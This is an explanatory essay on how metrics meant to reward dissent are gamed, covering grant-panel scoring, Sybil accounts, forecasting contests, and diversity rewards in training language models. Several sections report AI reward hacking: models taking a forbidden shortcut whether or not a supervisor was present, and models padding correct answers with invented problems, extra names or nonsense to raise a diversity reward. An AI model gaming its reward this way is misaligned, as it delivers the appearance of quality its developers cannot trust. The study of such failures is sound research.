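# How metrics that reward dissent are gamed, and which designs resist it

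## What dissent metrics measure and three ways to game them

A dissent metric is any score, quota, weight or reward meant to protect or encourage disagreement. For example, a council might send a building plan to a public committee once six households object to it, a website might move curious comments to the top of the page, and an AI developer might train a model with extra reward for answers unlike those of other models. Each is meant to preserve useful objections under pressure to agree. But such a rule can respond only to what it measures, and a person or an AI system can often supply that without having any objection.

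Dissent is sincere when it reports what the dissenter believes, and manufactured when someone produces it to earn a reward, regardless of what they believe. Either kind can be right or wrong, since even a manufactured objection can be correct by luck.

### Why score dissent at all

A group that sets out to minimise conflict loses useful objections along with useless ones. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled and measured this loss in teams of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). In their model each agent holds a private belief and makes a public statement. When the majority view around an agent differs from its own belief, the agent states the majority view with probability c, the withholding rate. An agent that withholds then comes to hold the view it stated with probability a. An agent that speaks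 up may reconsider when it sees others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this reconsidering moves agents towards the right answer. A small minority that is right can win over a majority that is wrong only if

c < c\* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate c\* is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the correct minority shrinks each round until it disappears.

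In the experiments, each team member held some of the clues, and the team could find the answer only by pooling them. Mansuri and colleagues told some teams to answer honestly, told others to value cohesion, and gave a third group neither instruction. Teams told to value cohesion withheld dissent most often, and the teams furthest above their critical rate gained least from discussion. To check that withholding was the cause, the researchers set the withholding rate themselves in four models. Forcing every agent to go along with the majority removed nearly all the benefit of discussion.

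This is a good argument against a low-conflict goal, but a weaker one for rewarding disagreement. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents never to withhold their private answers, the gain rose in only one of the four models; in the other three, public statements already matched private answers. Models that reason before answering voiced their dissent fairly often but still failed to correct the group, because they tended to adopt the majority's answer. The formula also assumes that an agent who speaks against the majority is reporting its own belief, but a dissent metric rewards the statement whether or not the agent believes it.

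People respond to a lone objector too. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who took advice from several AI systems at once, found that a single minority voice weakened conformity and led participants to reconsider. This is a reason to protect such a voice, but also a reason to fake one, since faking a single voice takes little effort.

### Distance, wording and numbers

Some dissent metrics measure distance, meaning how far a position lies from what most others have said or chosen. In *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025) study a minority premium, an extra reward for making the less common choice. An analyst in their model earns a premium of k times the share of earlier analysts who made the other recommendation. If 80% of them said "buy", saying "sell" earns a premium of 0.8k and saying "buy" earns 0.2k. AI researchers have built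 similar rewards into training. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes one that favours responses far in meaning from the conversation so far and from what other agents are producing at the same time.

Other metrics are based on good-faith markers, which are features of wording, such as a hedge or an acknowledgement of the other side, that are taken as signs of good faith. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, used automatic classifiers to reorder the comments under two newspaper articles and showed the results to 460 American news readers. Under a political opinion piece, readers' average rating of the comments' trustworthiness rose from 1.89 in the site's own order to 2.33 with the most curious comments first and 2.35 with the most constructive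 first. Under an article about restaurants, neither reordering changed the rating significantly.

Third, a metric can count dissenters. Under the version of Leicester City Council's *Scheme of delegation* introduced in June 2021, a planning application goes to councillors instead of officials when the officials favour approval but written objections have come from six or more different addresses in the city. A petition counts as one objection, however many people sign it. In England, the government's draft guidance, *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions* (2026), rules out referring applications because objections have reached a certain number, and its consultation response, *Planning committee reform*, gave 31 October 2026 as the intended starting date. The stated aim is clarity and consistency, not the prevention of gaming.

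In some American rulemaking the threshold is lower still. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, describes "direct final" rules, which an agency publishes as final while still inviting comments. The rule takes effect only if no one submits a significant adverse comment. One objection is enough to stop it, but the objection must be substantive, which a plain head count doesn't require.

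Real proposals often mix these readings. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that platforms promote posts that score high on both predicted controversy and predicted civility of replies. The controversy prediction resembles a measure of distance. The civility prediction depends partly on wording, since posts that drew civil replies tended to contain more hedging and thanks.

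### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

The institution wants objections that would improve its decision. Distance, wording and numbers are all proxies for those objections, which are harder to observe. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the standard warning about proxies in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

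*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as what occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The mildest variant involves no cheating. If the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, choosing the cases with the highest M also favours cases where the noise raised the score, so their true value falls short of their score. A dissent metric has this problem even when everyone is honest, because the top-scoring objection may come from a sincere dissenter who is wrong.

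In the adversarial variant, someone else with different goals does the optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases, and dissent metrics are open to both. In one, the other party already wants something and exploits the fact that the institution will select on M. A rival applicant who wants a grant to fail needs no prize for objecting; it is enough that high-scoring objections cause delay. In the other, the institution creates the motive itself by attaching a reward, so that the other party's goal becomes

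new goal = old goal + M.

Economists call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In an example from Manheim that is closer to dissent, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, so the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Pupils then ask questions for the grade, and these are likely to get in the way of learning.

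The same point limits what the studies of wording can show. Saltz and colleagues reordered comments by people who had written them without such a ranking in mind. Seckin and colleagues used Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023, whose writers were not rewarded for hedging. Neither study tested whether the pattern it found holds once writers know that the wording is rewarded.

### The grant panel

A small example makes the attacks easier to compare. A panel that awards research grants invites objections to the proposals before it. It gives each objection a score and reads the highest scores first:

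D = 50d + 5m + 2n.

Here d is the share of the panel that disagrees with the objector, m is the number of phrases from a list of good-faith markers (at most 5), and n is the number of accounts backing the objection (at most 10). Each term is sensible, since the panel wants to hear views it does not already hold, prefers civil objectors, and takes a concern more seriously when several people share it.

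Suppose a reviewer finds a real flaw in a proposal's method. Three-fifths of the panel disagree with her, she uses one of the listed phrases, and three accounts back her objection. Someone else files an objection with no content.

| Term | Sincere objection | Empty objection | Attack that raises the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50d (distance) | d = 0.6, 30 points | d = 0.95, 47.5 points | manufactured dissent |
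| 5m (wording) | m = 1, 5 points | m = 5, 25 points | good-faith mimicry |
| 2n (numbers) | n = 3, 6 points | n = 10, 20 points | Sybils |
| D | 41 points | 92.5 points | |

In manufactured dissent, the objector raises d by taking the position the panel is least likely to hold. Moving from d = 0.6 to d = 0.95 adds 17.5 points, and the objector need not learn anything about the proposal. Ivanik and Lukyanov note the same risk for their analyst, whose premium might encourage more research but might also produce disagreement without new information.

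Good-faith mimicry raises m by producing good-faith markers without the openness they are meant to show. Four more phrases add 20 points, the largest gain of the three methods. This method probably also takes the least effort, since the objector only has to paste the phrases in. At these weights, one phrase counts as much as a tenth of the panel.

The third attack raises n. A Sybil is one of several false identities run by a single person or organisation, and seven of them added to three real backers bring 14 points. The term comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a network in practice cannot tell whether two distant participants are really two unless a central authority vouches for identities. If the network demands proof of effort, for example by making each account solve a computational puzzle, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the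 weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. Even this limit disappears if the network does not test all accounts at the same time, because one machine can solve the puzzles one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help for long, because once enough false accounts have joined, they can vouch for any number of others.

Douceur's remaining solution is an authority to vouch for identities, which need not be a formal one. Leicester's rule counts addresses, and a street address is harder to invent than an email account. The rule on petitions blocks another easy way to inflate the count. Nothing similar checks the grant panel's n, so only the cap of 10 limits the damage to 20 points.

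The attacks also work for someone who barely dissents. An objector with whom nine-tenths of the panel agree has d = 0.1, which is worth 5 points. With five stock phrases and ten accounts, that person scores 50 and ranks first, ahead of the sincere reviewer on 41.

The empty objection in the table scores higher than the sincere one on d, m and n, so it wins under any positive weights. Dropping terms doesn't change the result. Without the count of accounts, the sincere objection scores 35 and the empty one 72.5, and on distance alone they score 30 and 47.5. Manheim advises designers to "pre-game" a metric by imagining how people would exploit it before putting it to use. Doing this for D takes a few minutes and shows that no term in the formula depends on whether the objection is any good.

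### Who does the gaming

The attacker may be an individual, such as an applicant who wants a competitor's proposal to fail, or a reviewer whose standing depends on a record of independent thinking. It may also be an organisation, which can more easily pay for accounts and people to post from them. Manheim observes that employees almost always study the system that measures them and drift towards meeting its literal requirements, some on purpose and some not. A reviewer who learns over several years that hedged objections get read may start hedging without intending to deceive anyone.

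AI agents are another source of false dissenters. *More Isn't Always Better* warns that because AI systems are easy to copy, many instances could form an "artificial majority" that steers the people who consult them. The same copies could as easily form an artificial minority, which the n term rewards.

An AI model can also game a metric without intending to deceive, simply because developers train it on that metric. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier research on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not want. It concludes that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

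*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in small grid puzzles that keep two scores, a visible reward and a hidden one that tracks what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a shortcut runs through a forbidden area, and a supervisor is sometimes present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Every model tested favoured the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A deceptive model would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present, so the gap between the scores in this puzzle looks more like indifference to the rule than deceit.

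When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were capable enough at the start to find a strategy that raised the visible reward, and they settled on it before they found a safer one.

Grid puzzles have little in common with grant panels, but the pattern also appears when the reward is for being different. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for varied approaches to mathematics problems, with another AI model as judge. According to a second judge not used in training, the model's approaches became less varied.

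## Rewards for differing from the majority

The distance term in the grant panel's formula rewards an unusual position whether or not it is correct. An obvious fix is to reward accuracy as well. Researchers have studied a minority premium on top of a reward for being right, a prize for the most accurate forecaster among rivals, and a reward that goes only to people who are right when most others are wrong. All three need a question whose answer becomes known later, such as whether a share price rose, and under each, some people still earn more on average by saying something they do not believe.

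### The minority premium

In Ivanik and Lukyanov's model, people choose one after another between two actions, one of which is correct, and everyone sees all the earlier choices. Let z be the popularity of an action, which in the simplest version is the share of earlier people who chose it. Choosing the action pays

payoff = (1 if the action is correct, 0 if not) − kz.

This charge for popularity is equivalent to the premium for rarity described earlier, because the two payoffs differ only by the constant k.

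Suppose someone believes with probability q that the popular action is correct. She expects q − kz from choosing it and (1 − q) − k(1 − z) from choosing the other. Agreeing with the majority is the better choice only if

q ≥ 1/2 + k(z − 1/2).

With no premium, the cutoff is 1/2, so a person picks whichever action she thinks is more likely to be correct. If k is 0.5 and 90% of earlier people chose the popular action, the cutoff rises to 0.7. Someone who is 65% sure of the popular action then expects a payoff of 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 from agreeing and 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 from dissenting, so she dissents even though she thinks the majority is probably right.

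A premium of this size gives only moderately confident people a reason to choose against their own judgment. At k = 0.5 the cutoff cannot rise above 0.75, even if everyone so far has agreed, so anyone more than 75% sure of an answer always gives it. At k = 1 even very confident people can gain by choosing the answer they think is wrong. If 95% of earlier people chose one answer, someone who is 94% sure of it does better by choosing the other.

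The case for the premium is that research costs money. When earlier choices are convincing, a newcomer gains little from doing her own research, because almost nothing she might find would change her choice. The premium makes the popular action less attractive, until she is close to indifferent and even a weak finding could change her decision. Popularity also keeps shifting while people choose without doing research, so research can resume even though nobody has learned anything new.

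Ivanik and Lukyanov prove when this process leads the group to the truth, assuming that any fixed fee for research shrinks towards zero. At every level of public belief short of certainty, some piece of research must be worth its cost to a person whom popularity has brought as close to indifference as the premium allows. If findings follow a normal distribution and a finding of precision ρ costs κρ^β, the condition becomes k ≥ 1 and β > 1/2. β must exceed 1/2 because, at indifference, the value of weak research grows with the square root of its precision, so its cost must shrink faster than that as precision falls. The condition k ≥ 1 means that the premium must be at least as large as the reward for being right. A smaller premium cannot make a nearly certain person indifferent, so research stops before the group reaches the truth.

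Whether people keep learning also depends on how the scheme measures popularity. If z is the share of all choices so far, each new choice moves it less than the one before, and learning can continue. Ivanik and Lukyanov construct a case with k = 1 in which the latest choice instead gets a weight of 4/5. The first person does some research and chooses. Her choice raises the public belief in that action from 50% to only about 52%, but its popularity jumps to 0.9. The second person would have to be 90% sure to agree, and no research that could persuade her is worth the effort, so she dissents without doing any. The third person faces the opposite imbalance and dissents from the second. The choices alternate forever, which would look like a continuing debate to an outsider who saw only the choices, but nobody does research again and people are right half the time.

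Even where the premium keeps research going, it can lead some people to act against the findings. Suppose everyone has learned the correct answer and k is 2. If three-quarters of people choose correctly, the correct action pays 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the wrong one pays 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so nobody gains by switching. A quarter of people then knowingly choose the wrong action. In general, for k of 1 or more, the share of correct choices settles at (1 + k)/(2k).

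A second version of the model has a fixed fee for research, which means that people eventually stop buying it. Each finding costs 0.05 and points to the correct answer two-thirds of the time. Ivanik and Lukyanov's formulas then give these results:

| Premium k | Findings bought, on average | Chance that the final belief favours the correct answer | Long-run share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
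| 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 94% | 69% |

Up to a point, the premium improves beliefs enough to justify its use. Raising it above about 0.88 prompts no further research and only moves people away from the answer they think is correct. A designer would need to know the cost and quality of research to find that point, and real institutions rarely know either.

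The model also assumes that every observer knows k and the full record, so nobody changes their mind when they see a choice that the premium made predictable. A newspaper reader who sees an analyst recommend selling knows neither, and may take a dissent motivated by the premium as evidence.

### Prizes for the best forecast

Stating a probability gives a dissenter more room than choosing between two actions. It also allows a form of payment that leaves no reason to misreport. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief earns most on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. If a forecaster reports probability y, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, one common form of the score is

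score = 1 − (y − x)².

Someone who believes the probability is p lowers their average score by (y − p)² if they report y instead. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report scores 0.84 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.80. The score doesn't depend on what other people report, so differing from the majority brings no penalty for sincere dissenters and no gain for people who fake dissent.

Organisers seldom pay this way. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. Most contests therefore rank people by score and reward only the top, which removes the rule's incentive to report honestly. In their example, two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the one who says 0.8 wins only if the event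 doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it happens. Her expected score falls slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.82, but her chance of the prize rises from 20% to 80%.

In another of their examples, a prize directly rewards guessing differently from the others. Three people guess a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If all three give their honest estimate of 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead guesses just below 0.5, she wins almost half the time, although her estimate of the number has not changed.

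Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, work out how far forecasters exaggerate when each has private information. All forecasters start from the same public estimate m, which has precision ν (one divided by the variance). Each also sees a private signal s with precision τ. The honest forecast is a weighted average of m and s, with weight τ/(τ + ν) on s. If m and s are equally precise, that weight is 0.5, so a public estimate of 2% growth and a private signal of 4% give an honest forecast of 3%.

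With a very large number of forecasters, one of them wins only if the outcome lands on her forecast, and she shares the prize with everyone who named the same figure. Her expected prize from forecasting c is therefore

(how likely she thinks the outcome c is) / (how many rivals would have forecast c if c were the outcome).

The top line peaks at the honest forecast, so it barely falls when c moves slightly. The bottom line falls as c moves away from the public estimate, because rivals cluster around that estimate. A forecaster therefore gains more than they lose by moving c slightly further from the public estimate than their honest forecast.

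To find where this stops, set m to zero and suppose that every rival puts weight C on the private signal. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the expected prize is

−½(τ + ν)(c − τs/(τ + ν))² + ½τ(1 − C)²c²/C².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

(τ + ν)c − τs = τ(1 − C)²c/C².

In equilibrium her own best forecast must follow the same rule as everyone else's, so c = Cs. Substituting this and simplifying leaves

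νC² + τC − τ = 0.

When τ and ν are equal, the equation becomes C² + C − 1 = 0, so C is about 0.618. The forecaster who expects 3% growth announces 3.24%.

People with the least private information exaggerate its weight the most, proportionally. If private information is a quarter as precise as public information, its weight is 0.20 in an honest forecast and 0.39 in a contest forecast. If it is four times as precise, the weights are 0.80 and 0.83. As private information vanishes, forecasts spread out as widely as the outcome itself might, rather than gathering at the public estimate, and all of that disagreement comes from exaggeration.

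*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for yes-or-no events. When enough forecasters share the same belief and compete for one prize, every forecast in equilibrium is either 0 or 1. For example, if ten people all put the chance of rain at 70%, but seven say 100% and three say 0%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Switching from 100% to 0% would mean sharing a 30% chance among four, and switching the other way would mean sharing a 70% chance among eight, so nobody gains by switching. Anyone who honestly said 70% would never win. The winner is simply lucky, so an organisation that hired the winner for skill would be making a mistake.

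The group's average in this example is still 70%, so the damage depends on how the reader uses the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports. The average doesn't help someone who reads individual forecasts to learn what the dissenters think.

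### Do more questions cure the problem?

Forecasters have long assumed that exaggeration stops helping once a contest has many questions, because luck evens out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives this some support. The paper simulates a perfectly informed forecaster competing with 30 others for a top-three place. In a contest of five questions, the forecaster placed 13.46% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

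Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters competing for the highest total score won't always report roughly what they believe, even when there are many events. Suppose one forecaster knows the likelier outcome of each of many independent events and that it has a 90% chance of happening, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them only when more than 70% of the events go as she expected. If she says 70%, she needs only more than 60%. With 32 or more events, she is better off saying 70% than staying close to what she believes.

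Weaker players in a forecasting contest exaggerate because they want a more variable score, while a strong player who is far ahead wants a steadier score and moves towards the crowd, like a sports team protecting a lead. This is bad for anyone hoping to protect useful dissent, since the best-informed dissenter gains by toning down her disagreement. Monroe and colleagues do find that two forecasters are approximately honest when both are unsure which of them is better and how the events will turn out. Those conditions are more likely in a contest with few questions than in one long enough to separate the strong from the weak.

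Some contestants openly take their rivals' likely entries into account when choosing their own. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. He modelled the games, built "a model of what the competitors are likely to submit", and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

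Rank prizes also discourage people from giving reasons, which are usually the most useful part of an objection. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten told them he had commented less over time because sharing did not benefit him, especially in tournaments with money prizes. This evidence is only suggestive, since people may also skip comments because they take time to write.

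### Analysts who exaggerate and analysts who herd

Outside formal contests, forecasters also care about their reputations, which can lead them to forecast closer to the consensus. The forecaster described earlier has a public estimate of 2%, a private signal of 4% and an honest forecast of 3%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer her signal from her forecast, and will later judge her by how close that signal was to the outcome. She expects the outcome to be near 3%, so she wants them to think her signal was 3%. To give that impression, she must forecast 2.5%.

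*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the contest and reputation motives in one model. Forecasters exaggerate if the contest motive dominates and shade their forecasts towards the public estimate if the reputation motive does. They are honest only when the two motives cancel out exactly.

The field evidence is mixed. If analysts are honest, the outcome should fall above the forecast half the time, whether the analyst was more or less optimistic than the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues report that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tested this and found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Chen and Jiang (2005) likewise found that analysts put too much weight on their private information. But Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus,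 as one would expect if analysts normally herd and investors treat a departure from the consensus as a sign of strong evidence. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found more herding among less experienced analysts, who still have to build a reputation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a prize for rank. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that analysts who privately know their own ability might exaggerate to show it off, and overconfidence would also lead people to overweight their own information. They also cite Keane and Runkle's objection that analysts' errors are correlated with one another, which makes some of the statistical tests look stronger than they are. The studies do show that people can disagree either more or less in what they publish than in what they believe.

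### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their repair is to choose the winner by lottery. In a contest with n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others),

where the score comes from a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the only way to improve her chance is to raise her own expected score, which means reporting honestly. Consider again the person who believes 0.8 and faces a rival who says 0.9. Honesty now gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, and saying 0.95 gives her 49.4%.

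Skill counts for little in this design because the formula never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning. In a contest of 100 people, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy provided that information about one event doesn't help forecasters predict the others.

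The lottery removes the reward for manufactured dissent, but it does not prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person enters under several names. Each of the n accounts starts with a 1/n chance of winning, so if one person enters under ten names alongside ten honest people, and all twenty accounts give the same forecast, that person has half the total chance of winning. Sempere and Lawsen point out that under ordinary relative scores, a forecaster could also improve her standing by creating puppet accounts that forecast badly.

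### Paying only those who are right when most are wrong

Witkowski and colleagues aim to draw out beliefs that people already hold, whereas Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, study how rewards affect what people choose to find out. In their model, many factors together decide a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a country's economy will grow faster than its trend. Each factor points to yes or no, and some carry more weight than others. Each agent can look at only one factor and votes the way it points, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Agents who earn little copy the factor choices of agents who earn more.

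Mann and Helbing compared three ways to pay an agent whose vote turns out to be correct, where z is the share of agents who voted the same way:

- Binary rewards pay a fixed amount of 1.
- Market rewards pay 1/z, so that everyone who was right shares a fixed sum.
- Minority rewards pay 1 if z is less than one half, and nothing otherwise.

Under binary rewards, almost everyone watched the single most important factor. Market rewards spread attention more widely, but in a problem with 10,000 factors, about 90% of them still got essentially no attention. The group was right only about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% when agents were spread evenly over all the factors. With minority rewards, the group was right almost 100% of the time.

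Minority rewards work in the model because agents can earn them only when the group is wrong. The rewards then go to agents watching factors that the group had neglected, and others copy those agents. This continues until the number of agents watching each factor is proportional to its importance. At that point, the vote accurately reproduces the process that decides the outcome.

This success creates a practical problem, because a group that is almost never wrong almost never triggers a payment. Mann and Helbing avoid this in their simulations by rescaling rewards so that the average agent always earns the same amount. A real institution would have to save its budget for rare, very large prizes or let the incentive fade as the group improved.

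A more serious difficulty is that Mann and Helbing's agents choose which factor to observe but always report it honestly. Suppose a voter is 70% sure that the answer is A and expects most people to vote for A. If she votes A, she expects to earn nothing, because whenever she is right, the majority is right too. If she votes B, she earns 1 whenever the answer is B, or 0.3 on average, so she does better by voting against her own belief.

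The condition for this is simple. Voting A pays when A is correct and the majority says B, and voting B pays when B is correct and the majority says A. If one vote cannot change the majority, voting B is the better choice exactly when

probability of a majority for A > probability that A is correct.

An agent therefore votes against her belief whenever she is more certain of what the majority will say than of the answer. This position is common because people can often guess the majority view on a question whose answer nobody knows.

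If everyone reasons this way, the expected majority may not appear. In a large group where everyone is 70% sure of A and has no other information, voting A and voting B pay equally only if the chance of a majority for A is also 70%. People would have to vote almost at random to produce that chance. The majority would then be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 if everyone voted honestly. Market rewards can also pay more for voting against one's own belief. If 90% of the group votes A, someone who is 70% sure of A expects a reward of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for voting A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for voting B. Only binary rewards always pay most for the answer one believes, but they led to the narrowest range of information.

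### Strategic agents who choose in turn

*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2023) drops the assumption that agents are automatically honest. Its agents choose between A and B one after another, see all the earlier choices, and rationally pick the option they expect to bring the greatest reward. If the reward is simply 1 for a correct choice, they tend to follow earlier agents. This makes the average individual more accurate but the majority less accurate, because a few early mistakes can mislead many later agents.

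His remedy is to divide the reward for an option by Q each time someone chooses it, where Q is the odds that a person choosing alone is right. If such a person is right two-thirds of the time, Q is 2, and a correct choice earns 1 for the first person to choose an option, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Suppose two people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B. Their choices make A four times as likely to be right as B, but a correct choice of A now earns a quarter as much as a correct choice of B. These effects cancel, so the third person does best by following her own private evidence.

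Her vote may then contradict her belief. Suppose her evidence favours B by two to one but, combined with the earlier choices, leaves her about 67% sure of A. Choosing A is worth 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 to her, and choosing B is worth 1/3, so she votes B. The vote is insincere, but the group needs it because it adds her evidence to the count, whereas a vote for A would only have repeated what the first two people contributed. With 25 people who are each right two-thirds of the time, independent votes of this kind produce a correct majority about 96% of the time.

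The scheme has a drawback for individuals, who are wrong more often than if they had followed the others. It also needs the right rate of reduction, and the designer may not know Q in advance. Mann tested other rates in groups of 3 to 25 and found that a fairly wide range still did better than the flat reward, particularly in larger groups and on easier questions. A rate that was far too steep did worse than no reduction.

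Mann assumes that agents know the reward rule and the quality of everyone's information, that their private evidence is independent, and that none of it is systematically misleading. He says experiments must test whether real people would respond as his model predicts. He also insists that the reward still depend on being right. Political commentators, in his example, seldom have to make checkable predictions, and extra credit for rarity would only encourage them to "identify and state a unique opinion without regard for its accuracy".

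## AI models trained on rewards for being different

After a language model has learned to produce text, developers usually train it further by rewarding the answers that people or automatic judges prefer. This improves the answers but makes them more alike. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained only for quality to recommend a city to visit, and it named Tokyo 97 times out of 100.

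Researchers have therefore added a second reward for answers that differ from one another. Like the minority premium, it rewards difference from what others have said, but here the "others" are usually more answers from the same model. It is not quite a reward for dissent, because an unusual answer need not contradict anything, but models game it in much the same way.

### Paying for distance

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. To reward difference, the training program samples several answers to the same question, usually between four and ten. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between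 two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine. The program then adds the distance to the ordinary reward for quality:

reward = quality + w × distance,

where w sets how much difference counts.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the sampled answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

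Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a maths problem is so hard that all four sampled answers are wrong, and they earn distance bonuses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The last answer has an advantage of 1.73. With no bonus and one correct answer, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the correct answer would also have an advantage of 1.73. Training therefore pushes the model towards the oddest wrong answer as strongly as it would push towards a right one. Making the bonus ten times smaller doesn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The bonus alone also determines the advantages when all four answers are right.

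How the program combines the distances also matters. The simplest method, averaging them over all pairs, favours two opposed camps over four separate ideas. If two answers point in one direction and two in exactly the opposite direction, their average distance is 1.33, whereas four answers at right angles to one another average 1. Chen and colleagues instead use a determinant, which measures the volume that the arrows span. For two answers with cosine c, it equals 1 − c². A near-copy of an existing answer brings the volume close to zero, so the two camps score 0 and the four separate ideas score 1.

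The city test showed the same effect. A model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times out of 100. A model rewarded for the determinant recommended eleven cities, but 45 of its 100 answers were Budapest.

### Padding, extra names and nonsense

Even with a better formula for distance, a model can produce differences that nobody wants. Chen and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. The model learned to solve the problem, which earned the first reward, and then add unrelated text, which raised the second. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then went on to a multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

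The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the question, so that irrelevant text would earn little. The model gamed this reward too. After correctly calculating that a man called Bobby took five hours of breaks over five days, it made up and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, found a similar weakness in a reward that does not use embeddings. They sampled ten stories for each prompt and wanted the named people and places to vary. For each name in a story, they calculated the share of the other nine stories that also used it. The reward was

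(1 − average share)^h.

Suppose a story contains two names, one that appears in all ten stories and one that appears nowhere else. The average share is 0.5. If the model adds eight names that no other story uses, the average falls to 0.1, although the overused name is still there. With h = 5, the value the researchers chose for their final experiments, the reward rises from 0.03 to 0.59. The trained model exploited this, using an average of 62 different names in each group of ten stories, compared with 28 before training.

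A diversity reward did even worse in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, which studied conversations among AI models that lasted hundreds of rounds. The researchers tried 13 ways of making the conversations more varied. Only training on a diversity reward significantly increased the distance between separate conversations, and the transcripts showed that this happened because the models had started repeating nonsense that differed from one conversation to the next. Variety within a conversation did not reliably increase.

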